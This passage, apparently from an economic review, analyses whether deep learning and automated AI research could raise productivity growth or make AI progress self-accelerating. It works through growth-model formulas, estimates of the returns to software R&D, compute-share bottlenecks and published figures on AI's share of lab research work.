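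This calculation assumes that growth starts from its old rate, but labs that switch to deep learning will also want more equipment immediately. A lab that goes from a 5% to a 34% capital share without cutting staff needs ten times as much research capital. With a β of 0.209, that increase raises the flow of new knowledge by about 60%. Growth could then reach 1.4% as soon as the equipment is in place, if the switch itself doesn't make research less productive. Growth in the first few decades may therefore depend more on how quickly labs buy equipment than on the long-run formula.

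Adoption will also be gradual and perhaps incomplete. Besiroglu and colleagues assume a single shock that hits all research, but they acknowledge that slower diffusion would lengthen the transition and that some fields may be unable to use the technique. If β for the whole economy is an average across fields and half of all research adopts the technique, the formula gives growth of 1.3%, only 38% of the way from 0.9% to 2.1%. The gain is less than half the full gain because the loop magnifies each increase in β more than the last.

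US productivity data don't yet show a clear acceleration. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy had entered a period of high growth by the end of 2025. It estimated 57% based on output per hour but only 21% based on total factor productivity. Total factor productivity grew by 1.1% over the year to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, close to its long-run average. These data are weak evidence against a rapid effect and hardly bear on a slow one.

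### Permanent growth and one-off gains

Many forecasts of AI's economic effect concern a one-time gain in output rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.55% to total factor productivity and 0.90% to GDP over ten years. Trammell and Korinek note that his analysis focuses on the production of goods and services, not on research. If AI lets firms produce the same goods with fewer workers, output rises and then returns to its old growth rate.

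A permanent rise in the growth rate eventually raises output by more than any such gain, because it keeps adding to output each year. But if growth starts from its old rate and adjusts as slowly as described above, raising total factor productivity by 0.55% takes about 23 years with the study's elasticities, and about 42 years if β + γ stays fixed. After a century, knowledge would be 17% higher than without the switch in the first case and 4.5% higher in the second.

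One-off gains in research productivity also have lasting effects. If a new technique makes all research 10% more productive but doesn't change the exponents, the growth rate jumps by 10% and then gradually returns to its earlier level over many decades. With the exponents of conventional research, knowledge ends up 22% higher than it would have been. Deep learning could therefore be very valuable to science even if it didn't change long-run growth.

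### When compute outgrows other capital

The growth model contains only one kind of capital, which grows at the same rate as output, about 3% a year in the forecast. This is realistic for ordinary capital, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that capital input in American business grew by 2.7% in 2025. But compute grows far faster. According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. With a β of 0.209, research capital that grows by 2.7% a year increases the flow of new knowledge by about 0.6% a year, while research compute that doubles every ten months increases it by 19% a year.

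Part of that growth comes from higher spending, which can't grow faster than the economy forever. Spending can still rise a lot for now, since Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2% of US GDP. The rest comes from chips that do more for the same money, and this could continue after spending levels off.

The forecast leaves out such price falls, even though the vision study measured compute in operations, not dollars. One can add them to the model. If the price of an operation falls at a rate q relative to other goods, research compute grows at g + n + q, and the long-run growth rate becomes

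g = [(β + γ)n + βq] / (1 − β − θ).

A price fall of 5% a year would raise the forecast for the 34% share from 2.1% to 5.8%, and a fall of 30% a year would raise it to about 28%.

The last figure is not credible as a forecast, and the formula could overstate growth for several reasons. Chip prices fall because of research, which is subject to the same drag as other research, so q won't stay at 30% indefinitely. If σ is below 1, β shrinks as compute gets cheaper. And if much of the vision β reflects larger training runs of known methods, cheaper compute will produce better models without a matching rise in the knowledge that makes the whole economy more productive. Still, falling prices tend to raise growth, so 2.1% to 2.4% is not an upper bound, even if the study's treatment of γ makes that range too high in other respects.

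### As β + θ approaches 1

The closer β + θ is to 1, the more the loop magnifies the effect of small differences in β on growth. With the study's γ and θ, the approximate 90% interval for the first pooled capital share, 23% to 48%, implies growth of 1.4% to 5.9%. At a share of 56%, β reaches 0.5 and β + θ reaches 1. The intervals for object detection extend above 56%, so the data on that task don't rule out a β for which the model has no steady growth rate.

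At exactly 1, new knowledge leads to enough extra research to sustain its own growth. Le Van and colleagues show that balanced growth is then possible only if the population is constant. With a constant population, the growth rate depends on saving and research efficiency, as in models like Romer's. If the population grows, the growth rate rises year after year.

Above 1, growth accelerates even with a constant population. The formula gives a negative number, which is meaningless because the economy never settles on a balanced path. Mathematically, output becomes infinite at a finite date, so some limit outside the model would have to stop this first.

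But the acceleration can be slow. If the capital share is 67%, as spending at the leading AI companies suggests, and γ is 0.4, then β is about 0.8 and β + θ is 1.3. With n at 1% and capital keeping pace with output, growth that starts at 1% would take about 43 years to reach 2% and roughly 130 years to become infinite. If β + γ stays at 0.42 instead, the same capital share gives steady growth of 1.9%.

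In the extreme case, research needs no people and capital takes over all of γ as well. With β + γ at 0.42, θ at 0.5 and n at 1%, long-run growth is 5.3% a year. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating all research would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They expect a period of much faster growth before the economy settles at that rate, as large amounts of capital move into research.

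## Testing whether automated AI research would speed itself up

In the economy-wide growth model, research machines accumulate only as fast as people save money and build them. AI systems doing AI research would create a much faster feedback loop, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then improve the software again. Whether each round would be quicker than the last depends on how fast the supply of AI labour grows compared with how fast further improvements get harder to find.

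### The condition for self-acceleration

Start with the equation Ȧ = B R^λ A^θ, where R is research effort, and leave aside the compute that experiments need. Let A be software quality, measured by how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of researchers. So R = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this and dividing by A gives

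Ȧ/A = B k^λ A^(λ + θ − 1).

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ + θ is above 1. Put another way, r = λ/(1 − θ) has to be above 1. (From here on, r stands for the returns to research effort, not the price of compute.)

When software quality doubles, it takes 2^(1/r) times as many researchers to keep up the same percentage growth. If research is automated, the doubling also supplies twice as many researchers. Progress therefore slows if r is 0.8, since 2.4 times as many are needed, and speeds up if r is 1.25, since only 1.7 times as many are needed.

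Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out two assumptions behind this result. The first is that the stock of chips stays constant, which makes acceleration look harder than it would be for a lab that is adding chips. The second is that thinking is the only input to software progress, which makes acceleration look too easy if researchers also need to run experiments.

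### Adding compute for experiments

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which AI research would keep accelerating if AI supplied the labour but the compute for experiments stayed fixed. Which condition applies depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers.

| σ | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ + θ > 1 | Extra researchers can make up for the missing compute |
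| Exactly 1 | γ + θ > 1 | Extra researchers always help, but only with their own elasticity |
| Below 1 | θ > 1 | Fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort |

The equation in the middle row is Ȧ = B K^β L^γ A^θ. K is constant and L is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(γ + θ − 1). If α is compute's share of research spending, γ equals (1 − α)λ, and the condition becomes (1 − α)r > 1.

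Whitfill and Wu call the condition in the bottom row fairly implausible. If θ were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers would already make progress at an ever-increasing rate, which is hard to reconcile with the history of research. Even if σ is below 1, progress could still accelerate temporarily, because research effort can grow a great deal before it nears the ceiling.

The existing estimates of σ are too weak to show which row applies. More work has gone into estimating r.

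### Estimates of r

Before 2024, hardly anyone had estimated r for software. Erdil and colleagues estimated it for five kinds of software, listed here with 90% intervals. The interval for chess was calculated from the estimate's standard error.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | varied | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
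| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

SAT solvers search for variable values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

The chess data are by far the best. Stockfish's developers publish how much each new version improves playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent savings in computing time. They had 255 data points on progress and daily counts of the developers' tests. Simply dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times their estimate. But tests are closer to experimental compute than to researchers. A larger team of AI programmers with the same computers could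 not run more tests, so the chess estimate is weak evidence of what extra labour would achieve.

For each of the other four fields, the output data are a single average growth rate, and the input is the number of people who published on the subject. The figure for SAT solvers is particularly rough because it combines Moore's Law with a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues started from a deliberately vague prior, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on each growth rate. For computer vision, the result is almost the same as dividing one growth rate by the other.

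Epoch AI gave most weight to chess and concluded that the evidence did not strongly support self-acceleration through software alone. But software research still looks quite different from research in general. The same method gives an r of about 0.25 for the US economy, so after productivity doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes 16 times the research effort.

Ho and Whitfill updated the estimates in 2025, measuring research effort by the number of published papers and adding language models as a field. Their central values for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, excludes 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

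Counting papers in one field misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, the residual connections in language models owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure for language models, based on OpenAI's inputs after November 2022. With two thirds of the weight on compute and the rest on staff, the natural logarithm of research effort grew by about 1.15 a year. The logarithm of algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. This measure omits academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

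The two methods thus estimate r at 1.89 and 0.96 for the same technology, on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. The data suggest that r for AI software is near or above 1, but they are not enough to establish that it is above 1.

### Tenfold speed in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and 1 − θ, the measure of how fast ideas get harder to find, is 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

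A tenfold speed-up requires about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, in line with recent estimates of algorithmic progress. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Solving the equation exactly gives 15 months, because progress already speeds up during the first doubling, and gives infinite software quality less than two months later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down in the limit, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. Economists have usually tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, so even the tenfold point is far outside the tested conditions.

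The result also depends on the individual values of λ and θ, but the data mainly determine their ratio. When research effort and output both grow steadily, many pairs of values fit equally well. A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill describe such values as unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. The table shows the exact time to a tenfold speed-up for other values of λ, including 0.42, the lower of the two pooled sums of β and γ from the computer-vision papers.

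| r | λ = 1.40 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 20 months | 28 months | 67 months |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues' averages) | 15 months | 21 months | 50 months |
| 1.89 (language models) | 9 months | 12 months | 30 months |

Progress accelerates in every case, but the time needed ranges from under a year to more than five years. These times are all proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took eight months, as older estimates for language models suggest, they would be 78% longer.

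The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and full automation would probably bring a sudden increase in research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert work. That output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Because the number of tokens per task is uncertain, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

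Chan and colleagues list several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. The estimates may include gains that needed ever larger training runs, in which case r would be lower for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out progress made after pretraining, and including it would raise r. Errors in counting researchers could make the estimate too high or too low.

### How a high compute share stops the loop

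In the economy-wide model, a larger exponent on research capital speeds up growth. The opposite holds when AI automates research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then increases the amount of AI labour but not the compute available for experiments, so a larger exponent on compute weakens the feedback from software progress to further research.

The Cobb-Douglas condition, (1 − α)r > 1, shows how much this matters. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, r is 1.40/1.01, and the highest compute share that still allows self-acceleration is

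1 − 1.01/1.40 ≈ 28%.

| Compute share | Source of the share | r needed | (1 − α)r if r is 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Conventional business research | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 28% | Break-even | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 34% | Computer-vision papers, pooled | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| 44% | Computer-vision papers, highest | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| 67% | Training costs of leading AI models | 3.03 | 0.46 |

Automated AI research would easily pass this test if AI research were as labour-intensive as conventional business research, but it would fail at any of the compute shares estimated for AI research. Ho and Whitfill reach the same conclusion using a compute share of two thirds, which lowers all their central estimates to below the threshold of 1. The upper end of their interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, which still barely allows acceleration.

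The 28% break-even share is an illustration rather than a measured limit. It depends on the 1.40, which comes from counts of papers in a period when compute was also growing. The calculation is right if paper counts track all research inputs, including compute. If they track only people, some of the progress attributed to people came from growth in compute, and the size of the correction depends on how fast compute grew. At OpenAI, the logarithm of compute grew about 1.5 times as fast as the logarithm of staff, which would lower the break-even share to about 20%. If σ is above 1, a high compute share would not stop the loop.

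If σ is slightly below 1, acceleration can begin and then die out. Suppose σ is 0.83 and compute starts with a weight of 10% in research effort. As AI labour grows while compute stays fixed, compute becomes the scarcer input and its weight rises. Once the labour supply has grown about 500-fold, that weight passes 28% and progress starts to slow. If compute starts at 20%, the slowdown starts after only a ninefold increase.

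Automation can fail the test and still matter, because progress slows much less when the ratio is just below 1 than when it is far below. In a Cobb-Douglas model with Chan and colleagues' averages and a compute share of 34%, each doubling of software quality slows progress by only 6%. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the growth rate would still be 55% of its starting value. With a compute share of 67%, each doubling slows progress by 32%, and the growth rate after ten doublings would be 2% of its starting value.

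Labs also keep buying chips. If compute for experiments and for AI researchers grows steadily, progress doesn't fade to zero. With Cobb-Douglas, its rate settles at λ/(1 − θ − γ) times the growth rate of compute. For a share of 67% and OpenAI's recent growth rates, automation would make progress about twice as fast as the same equation gives with human researchers, but without self-sustaining acceleration.

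### How much research AI systems already do

All of this assumes full automation, which no lab has reached. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures on one company's progress toward full automation.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May) |
| Code added per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter) |
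| Speed-up of a small training program | about 3-fold (May 2025) | about 52-fold (April) |
| Choosing a better next step than a human researcher did | 51% of cases (November 2025) | 64% of cases (April) |

Each measure has a weakness, and Anthropic points out most of them. Lines of code measure quantity, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Speeding up the training program is far easier than choosing what to study, because the goal is fixed and the result is checked automatically. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The comparison of next steps covers 129 moments when a human researcher was about to go off course, so it doesn't show that Claude's judgement is generally better than people's. The steps were also judged by a separate copy of Claude.

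In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People often misjudge their own productivity, and quadrupling individual output would not necessarily quadruple the lab's progress.

One experiment comes closer to testing research as a whole. Anthropic had a group of agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size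 models.

According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

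If AI did this 26% of the work for free and staff moved to the remaining 74%, they could get 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much done when every task is needed in fixed proportion. If tasks can partly replace each other, with the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 2.2 times. A fourfold gain would therefore have to come largely from AI help with work that people still direct closely.

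### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also works for partial automation. It multiplies the strengths of the links in the loop:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

Each response is an elasticity. If any link is weak, the whole loop is weak, however strong the others are.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. For the last link, they use the relationship between training compute and the index, which gives a response of about 6.5, meaning that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product then exceeds 1 if one more point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

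The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, it has grown by an average factor of 1.09 per point, the sixteenth root of 4. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by less than 50%, but keeping up the pace would require a 100% increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

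Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this conclusion. Their review of the evidence includes an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year, which would put r at 2.1 if inputs grew threefold. On the other hand, the fourfold gain applies only to tasks that people do, and part of research effort is compute. The table gives the product of the three links, which has to exceed 1 for automated research to speed itself up.

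| r | Gain applies to all research effort | Compute share 34% | Compute share 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 1.89 (language models) | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 2.1 (tenfold growth in efficiency) | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Capital intensity matters here as well. Once compute has a realistic share, even the highest value of r leaves the loop below the threshold.

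The 9% is an average over 16 points, but whether automated research would speed itself up depends on the gain from the next one. If productivity had risen by only 20% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last eight, the recent gain per point would be about 15%. The calculation also combines a productivity estimate for Mythos Preview with index scores for other models. In a note for METR, two of the paper's contributors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

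A loop that passes the test might do so only for a while, because AI systems may be good at improving some parts of training and poor at others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary steps whose compute requirements add together. If each step uses half the compute and AI can improve only one of them, reducing that step's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, and then progress would stall. Some steps also have natural limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. These temporary speedups could look like the start of a lasting acceleration.

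### Cheaper researchers and better ones

The derivation of r > 1 treats better software as an increase in the number of researchers. This is exact if software improvements let a lab run the same AI system with less compute. But the estimates of r for vision and language models use training efficiency, and a lab that trains more efficiently may get a more capable system rather than one that takes less compute to run. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. If doubling training efficiency multiplied the effective number of researchers by only 1.5, r would have to exceed 1.7 instead of 1.

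The error could also go the other way, because some work may be beyond any number of mediocre researchers. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli separates efficiency, meaning output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do. Self-acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total supply of AI labour.

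Each part has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth in research staff, 0.86, with both measured in logarithms. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the capability estimate is less direct. It combines METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete with the spread of task lengths in METR's test. Each doubling of the length AI systems can complete automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training compute, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This assumes that real research has the same mix of short and long tasks as the test.

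Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. The more robust result is that efficiency has the weaker return in 80% of the simulations, and that knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The model leaves out the fixed compute for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a compute share of only about 7% or more would bring the efficiency returns from 1.07 to below 1. The model also counts superhuman skill at a task only as higher efficiency at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by AI systems with much better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue. Such an explosion is prominent in the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecasts.

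### How much work can happen at once

An exponent λ below 1 allows for some wasted effort when many researchers work at the same time, but the equation still implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any period, however short. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

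In an alternative model by the economist Philip Trammell, research effort and existing software quality are complements. The pace of progress then has a limit that depends on how good the software already is, no matter how many researchers a lab adds. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate, because human research teams have never grown fast enough to show where the limit is.

Large experiments may be particularly hard to speed up. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a lab with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips could quickly find the small improvements and then have to wait for chips to test the important ones.

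Training runs also take time, and some now last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality doubles every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast. A three-month run would then span more than six doublings, so its methods would be badly out of date by the time it finished. Labs could respond by shortening runs, which better methods make possible, or by repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues mention both options but find no direct evidence of how much either can help.

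## Judging the effect on the wider economy

Progress in AI laboratories raises living standards only if researchers in other fields use the new systems, their experiments keep pace, and firms turn the discoveries into better or cheaper products. The forecast of 2.1% to 2.4% productivity growth leaves out most of these steps, because it assumes that all research has the capital share estimated for computer vision and that new knowledge raises productivity at once.

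### Whether computer vision is typical

One reason to apply the vision estimates elsewhere is that deep-learning systems share designs and scaling laws. Besiroglu and colleagues add that progress on ImageNet has tended to carry over to other tasks. They cite Beyer and colleagues, who documented improvements in network design that helped first with images and then with language, audio and game playing. They also cite Henighan and colleagues, who found that the best model size for a given compute budget follows nearly the same rule for images, video, language and mathematics.

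Most projects also pay for work other than training models. Suppose a biology project spends 30% of its budget on work like computer vision, with a capital share of 34%, and the rest on conventional work, with a capital share of 9%, so its overall capital share is 16.5%. By the central study's method, long-run growth would be 1.1% a year if all research looked like this project, compared with 1.0% if it were all conventional and 2.1% if it all resembled computer vision.

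Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that scarce data will hold other fields back for long, because they think a larger model can make up for missing data. They point to a formula by Hoffmann and colleagues for a language model's loss, which adds a term that shrinks as the model grows to one that shrinks as the data grow. The formula supports their view only up to a point, because a larger model doesn't shrink the data term. If each term contributes 0.1 to the loss, a huge model removes the first 0.1, but the other 0.1 remains until someone collects more data.

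They expect the missing data to come from simulations, sensors and faster measuring instruments. These are capital too, so a field short of data could become more capital-intensive even if it spent little on chips. But laboratory instruments may not get cheaper as quickly as compute.

The vision data also can't show whether knowledge produced with deep learning is as useful to later researchers as other knowledge. Besiroglu and colleagues give reasons it could be less useful or more useful. A neural network may give the right answer without anyone understanding why, which leaves later researchers less to build on. But anyone can copy a trained network and adapt it to a related problem. Either effect would change θ and therefore any growth forecast.

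### Laboratories, trials and proofs

The best-known success in biology is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structure of proteins. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, compares its contribution with all the work that goes into a cancer drug. (He is not Charles Jones, the economist who developed the semi-endogenous growth model.) Researchers have to find a mutation that drives the cancer and work out what the affected protein looks like and does. They use electron microscopes, mass spectrometers and other instruments to study how chemical changes in the cell alter the protein's activity. Then they look for a compound that disrupts the protein without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold helps enormously with the protein's shape, but Benjamin Jones judges that this doesn't speed up drug design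 as a whole very much.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a similar point about the people who do such work. It classes only six of 14 tasks from an occupational survey of medical scientists as pure reasoning, such as writing papers and grant applications. The other eight include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. But they also include planning studies, and AI agents have since designed experiments by themselves in AI safety research, so six is probably too low a count for 2026 systems.

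In materials science and chemistry, AI mostly proposes candidates. GNoME, another DeepMind system, suggests new materials, and other programs plan the steps of a chemical synthesis. Benjamin Jones notes that such systems can find combinations that people would struggle to see or could find only at great cost. Someone still has to make the material and measure its properties, so more good suggestions may just mean a longer wait for laboratory testing.

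Mathematics has no such queue, and OpenAI's models began solving open problems in 2026. Benjamin Jones expects that a superhuman AI could enormously speed up progress in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but would help much less in drug development or particle physics. But a new theorem raises productivity only after people in other fields find a use for it, which limits how much faster mathematics would add to economic growth.

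These examples show what AI can do at particular tasks, but they don't measure how much faster a whole field now advances, which is what β and γ describe.

### When AI does 80% of the tasks

Benjamin Jones models how AI's performance on individual research tasks affects progress in a whole field. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many research tasks and gives a task to machines when they do it more cheaply than people. How much AI speeds up research then depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The last of these is an elasticity of substitution, σ, between tasks rather than between compute and researchers.

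If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by α%, where α is capital's share of research spending. The same small improvement therefore speeds up research almost four times as much in a field with computer vision's 34% share as in one with the 9% share of conventional business research.

If σ is below 1, large improvements have a smaller effect than this rule implies, because the tasks done by people become the constraint. With α at a third and σ at 0.5, even infinitely productive machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast unless they also took over more tasks.

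Suppose a laboratory has ten specialists, one for each stage of a project, and each stage takes ten days. AI learns to do eight of the stages almost instantly. The project then takes 20 days instead of 100, so it runs five times as fast. If the eight freed specialists can help with the other two stages, each of those stages has five people and takes two days. The project then takes four days, 25 times as fast as it was without AI.

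But some stages don't go faster with more people. If one of the two stages is growing a cell culture that needs ten days, all ten specialists can work on the other stage and finish it in a day. The project still takes 11 days, so the speed-up is only about ninefold.

The same thing happens when AI leaves equipment and materials unimproved. Benjamin Jones sets α at a third, because about two thirds of research spending goes to labour. (The remainder includes buildings and materials as well as machines, which is why it is so much higher than 9%.) If AI does its tasks at almost no cost, his model gives

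speed-up = [u + h(1 − α)]^(−1/(1−σ)),

where h is the fraction of people's tasks that people keep, and u is the fraction of the original budget that paid for equipment and materials AI doesn't improve. The table sets h at 0.2, so AI takes over 80% of people's tasks.

| Equipment and materials | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes all of them almost free | 18 times | 56 times | 422 times |
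| AI makes half of them almost free | 5.6 times | 11 times | 37 times |
| AI improves none of them | 3.0 times | 4.6 times | 9.8 times |

The top row is reasonable for mathematics, where equipment hardly matters. The bottom row is a better guide to a field that depends on microscopes, particle accelerators or animal trials. With σ at 0.5, such a field could become at most nine times as fast, even if AI did everything that people do now.

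Benjamin Jones favours a σ of about 0.5. He and Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated σ for hundreds of fields of science and technology, and the median was close to 0.5. That study compared teams made up of different people, so it may not apply to machines. He also notes that telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight almost without limit, yet progress in the fields that use them didn't explode.

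He also asks what would make research ten times as fast, an increase about as large as the jump in growth that came with the industrial revolution. With σ at 0.5, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of people's research tasks, no matter how well it did them, and all equipment would have to improve too. If AI did 80% of the tasks, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are today. Extending AI to more tasks therefore matters more than making it extremely good at a few.

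Researchers can directly measure the share of tasks that AI can do. PaperBench, a 2025 test, splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system at the time completed 21% of them. Newer systems should do much better, but a similar list for a drug project would include months of waiting for patients' results.

### From faster research to faster growth

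Even a huge speed-up in research raises growth by less as time goes on, because ideas get harder to find. If θ is −2, the value that Charles Jones derived for the US economy, and research effort grows by 3% a year, knowledge grows by 1% a year. If all research suddenly became ten times as fast, that growth rate would jump to 10%, then fall to 3.0% after ten years and 1.6% after thirty. Knowledge would eventually reach 2.2 times the level it would otherwise have reached. With the central study's θ of 0.5 and the same initial growth, the rate would still be about 7% after ten years.

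A second bottleneck appears when the economy combines the products of different fields. Faster progress in solar panels does little to lower the cost of nursing, and people spend a growing share of their income on whatever improves slowly. Benjamin Jones calls the combination a double bottleneck. A tenfold speed-up in a few fields would increase overall growth by much less than tenfold.

Jones and Tonetti calculate how tight this constraint could be. If AI did a set of tasks with infinite productivity, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of

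(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ now describes substitution between all the tasks in the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so with their σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If AI did half of all the work that people are paid for, about a third of GDP, output would rise by 18%. Jones and Tonetti consider this a small gain for infinite productivity. It would not feel small if it came within ten years, because it would add about 1.7 percentage points to growth each year. It also depends heavily on σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

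### The case for ordinary work

Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is far lower, with AI adding less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over the decade, the first estimate implies a total gain of about half a percent and the second about 7%. Acemoglu's analysis is mainly about production, so it is of little use for judging the effects of faster research, which would mostly come later.

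Epoch AI expects AI to have very large effects but disputes that they will come mainly through research. By official US estimates, research funded by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI doubles this to 0.4 points to allow for public research. Output per hour grew by 1.9% a year over the same period, so research accounts for only about a fifth of that growth. About half came from capital deepening (more equipment per worker), and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. If AI doubled the contribution of research, growth would rise from 1.9% to 2.3% a year.

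The estimate that research accounts for a fifth of growth is probably too low. In the growth model behind the central study's forecast, firms give each worker more capital because better technology makes it worthwhile, so some capital deepening results from research. With capital's exponent at a third, including that part raises research's contribution from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, or nearly a third of growth. Epoch AI also concedes that if research explains all productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, 1% more research spending raises output by about 0.3%, more than twice its own estimate.

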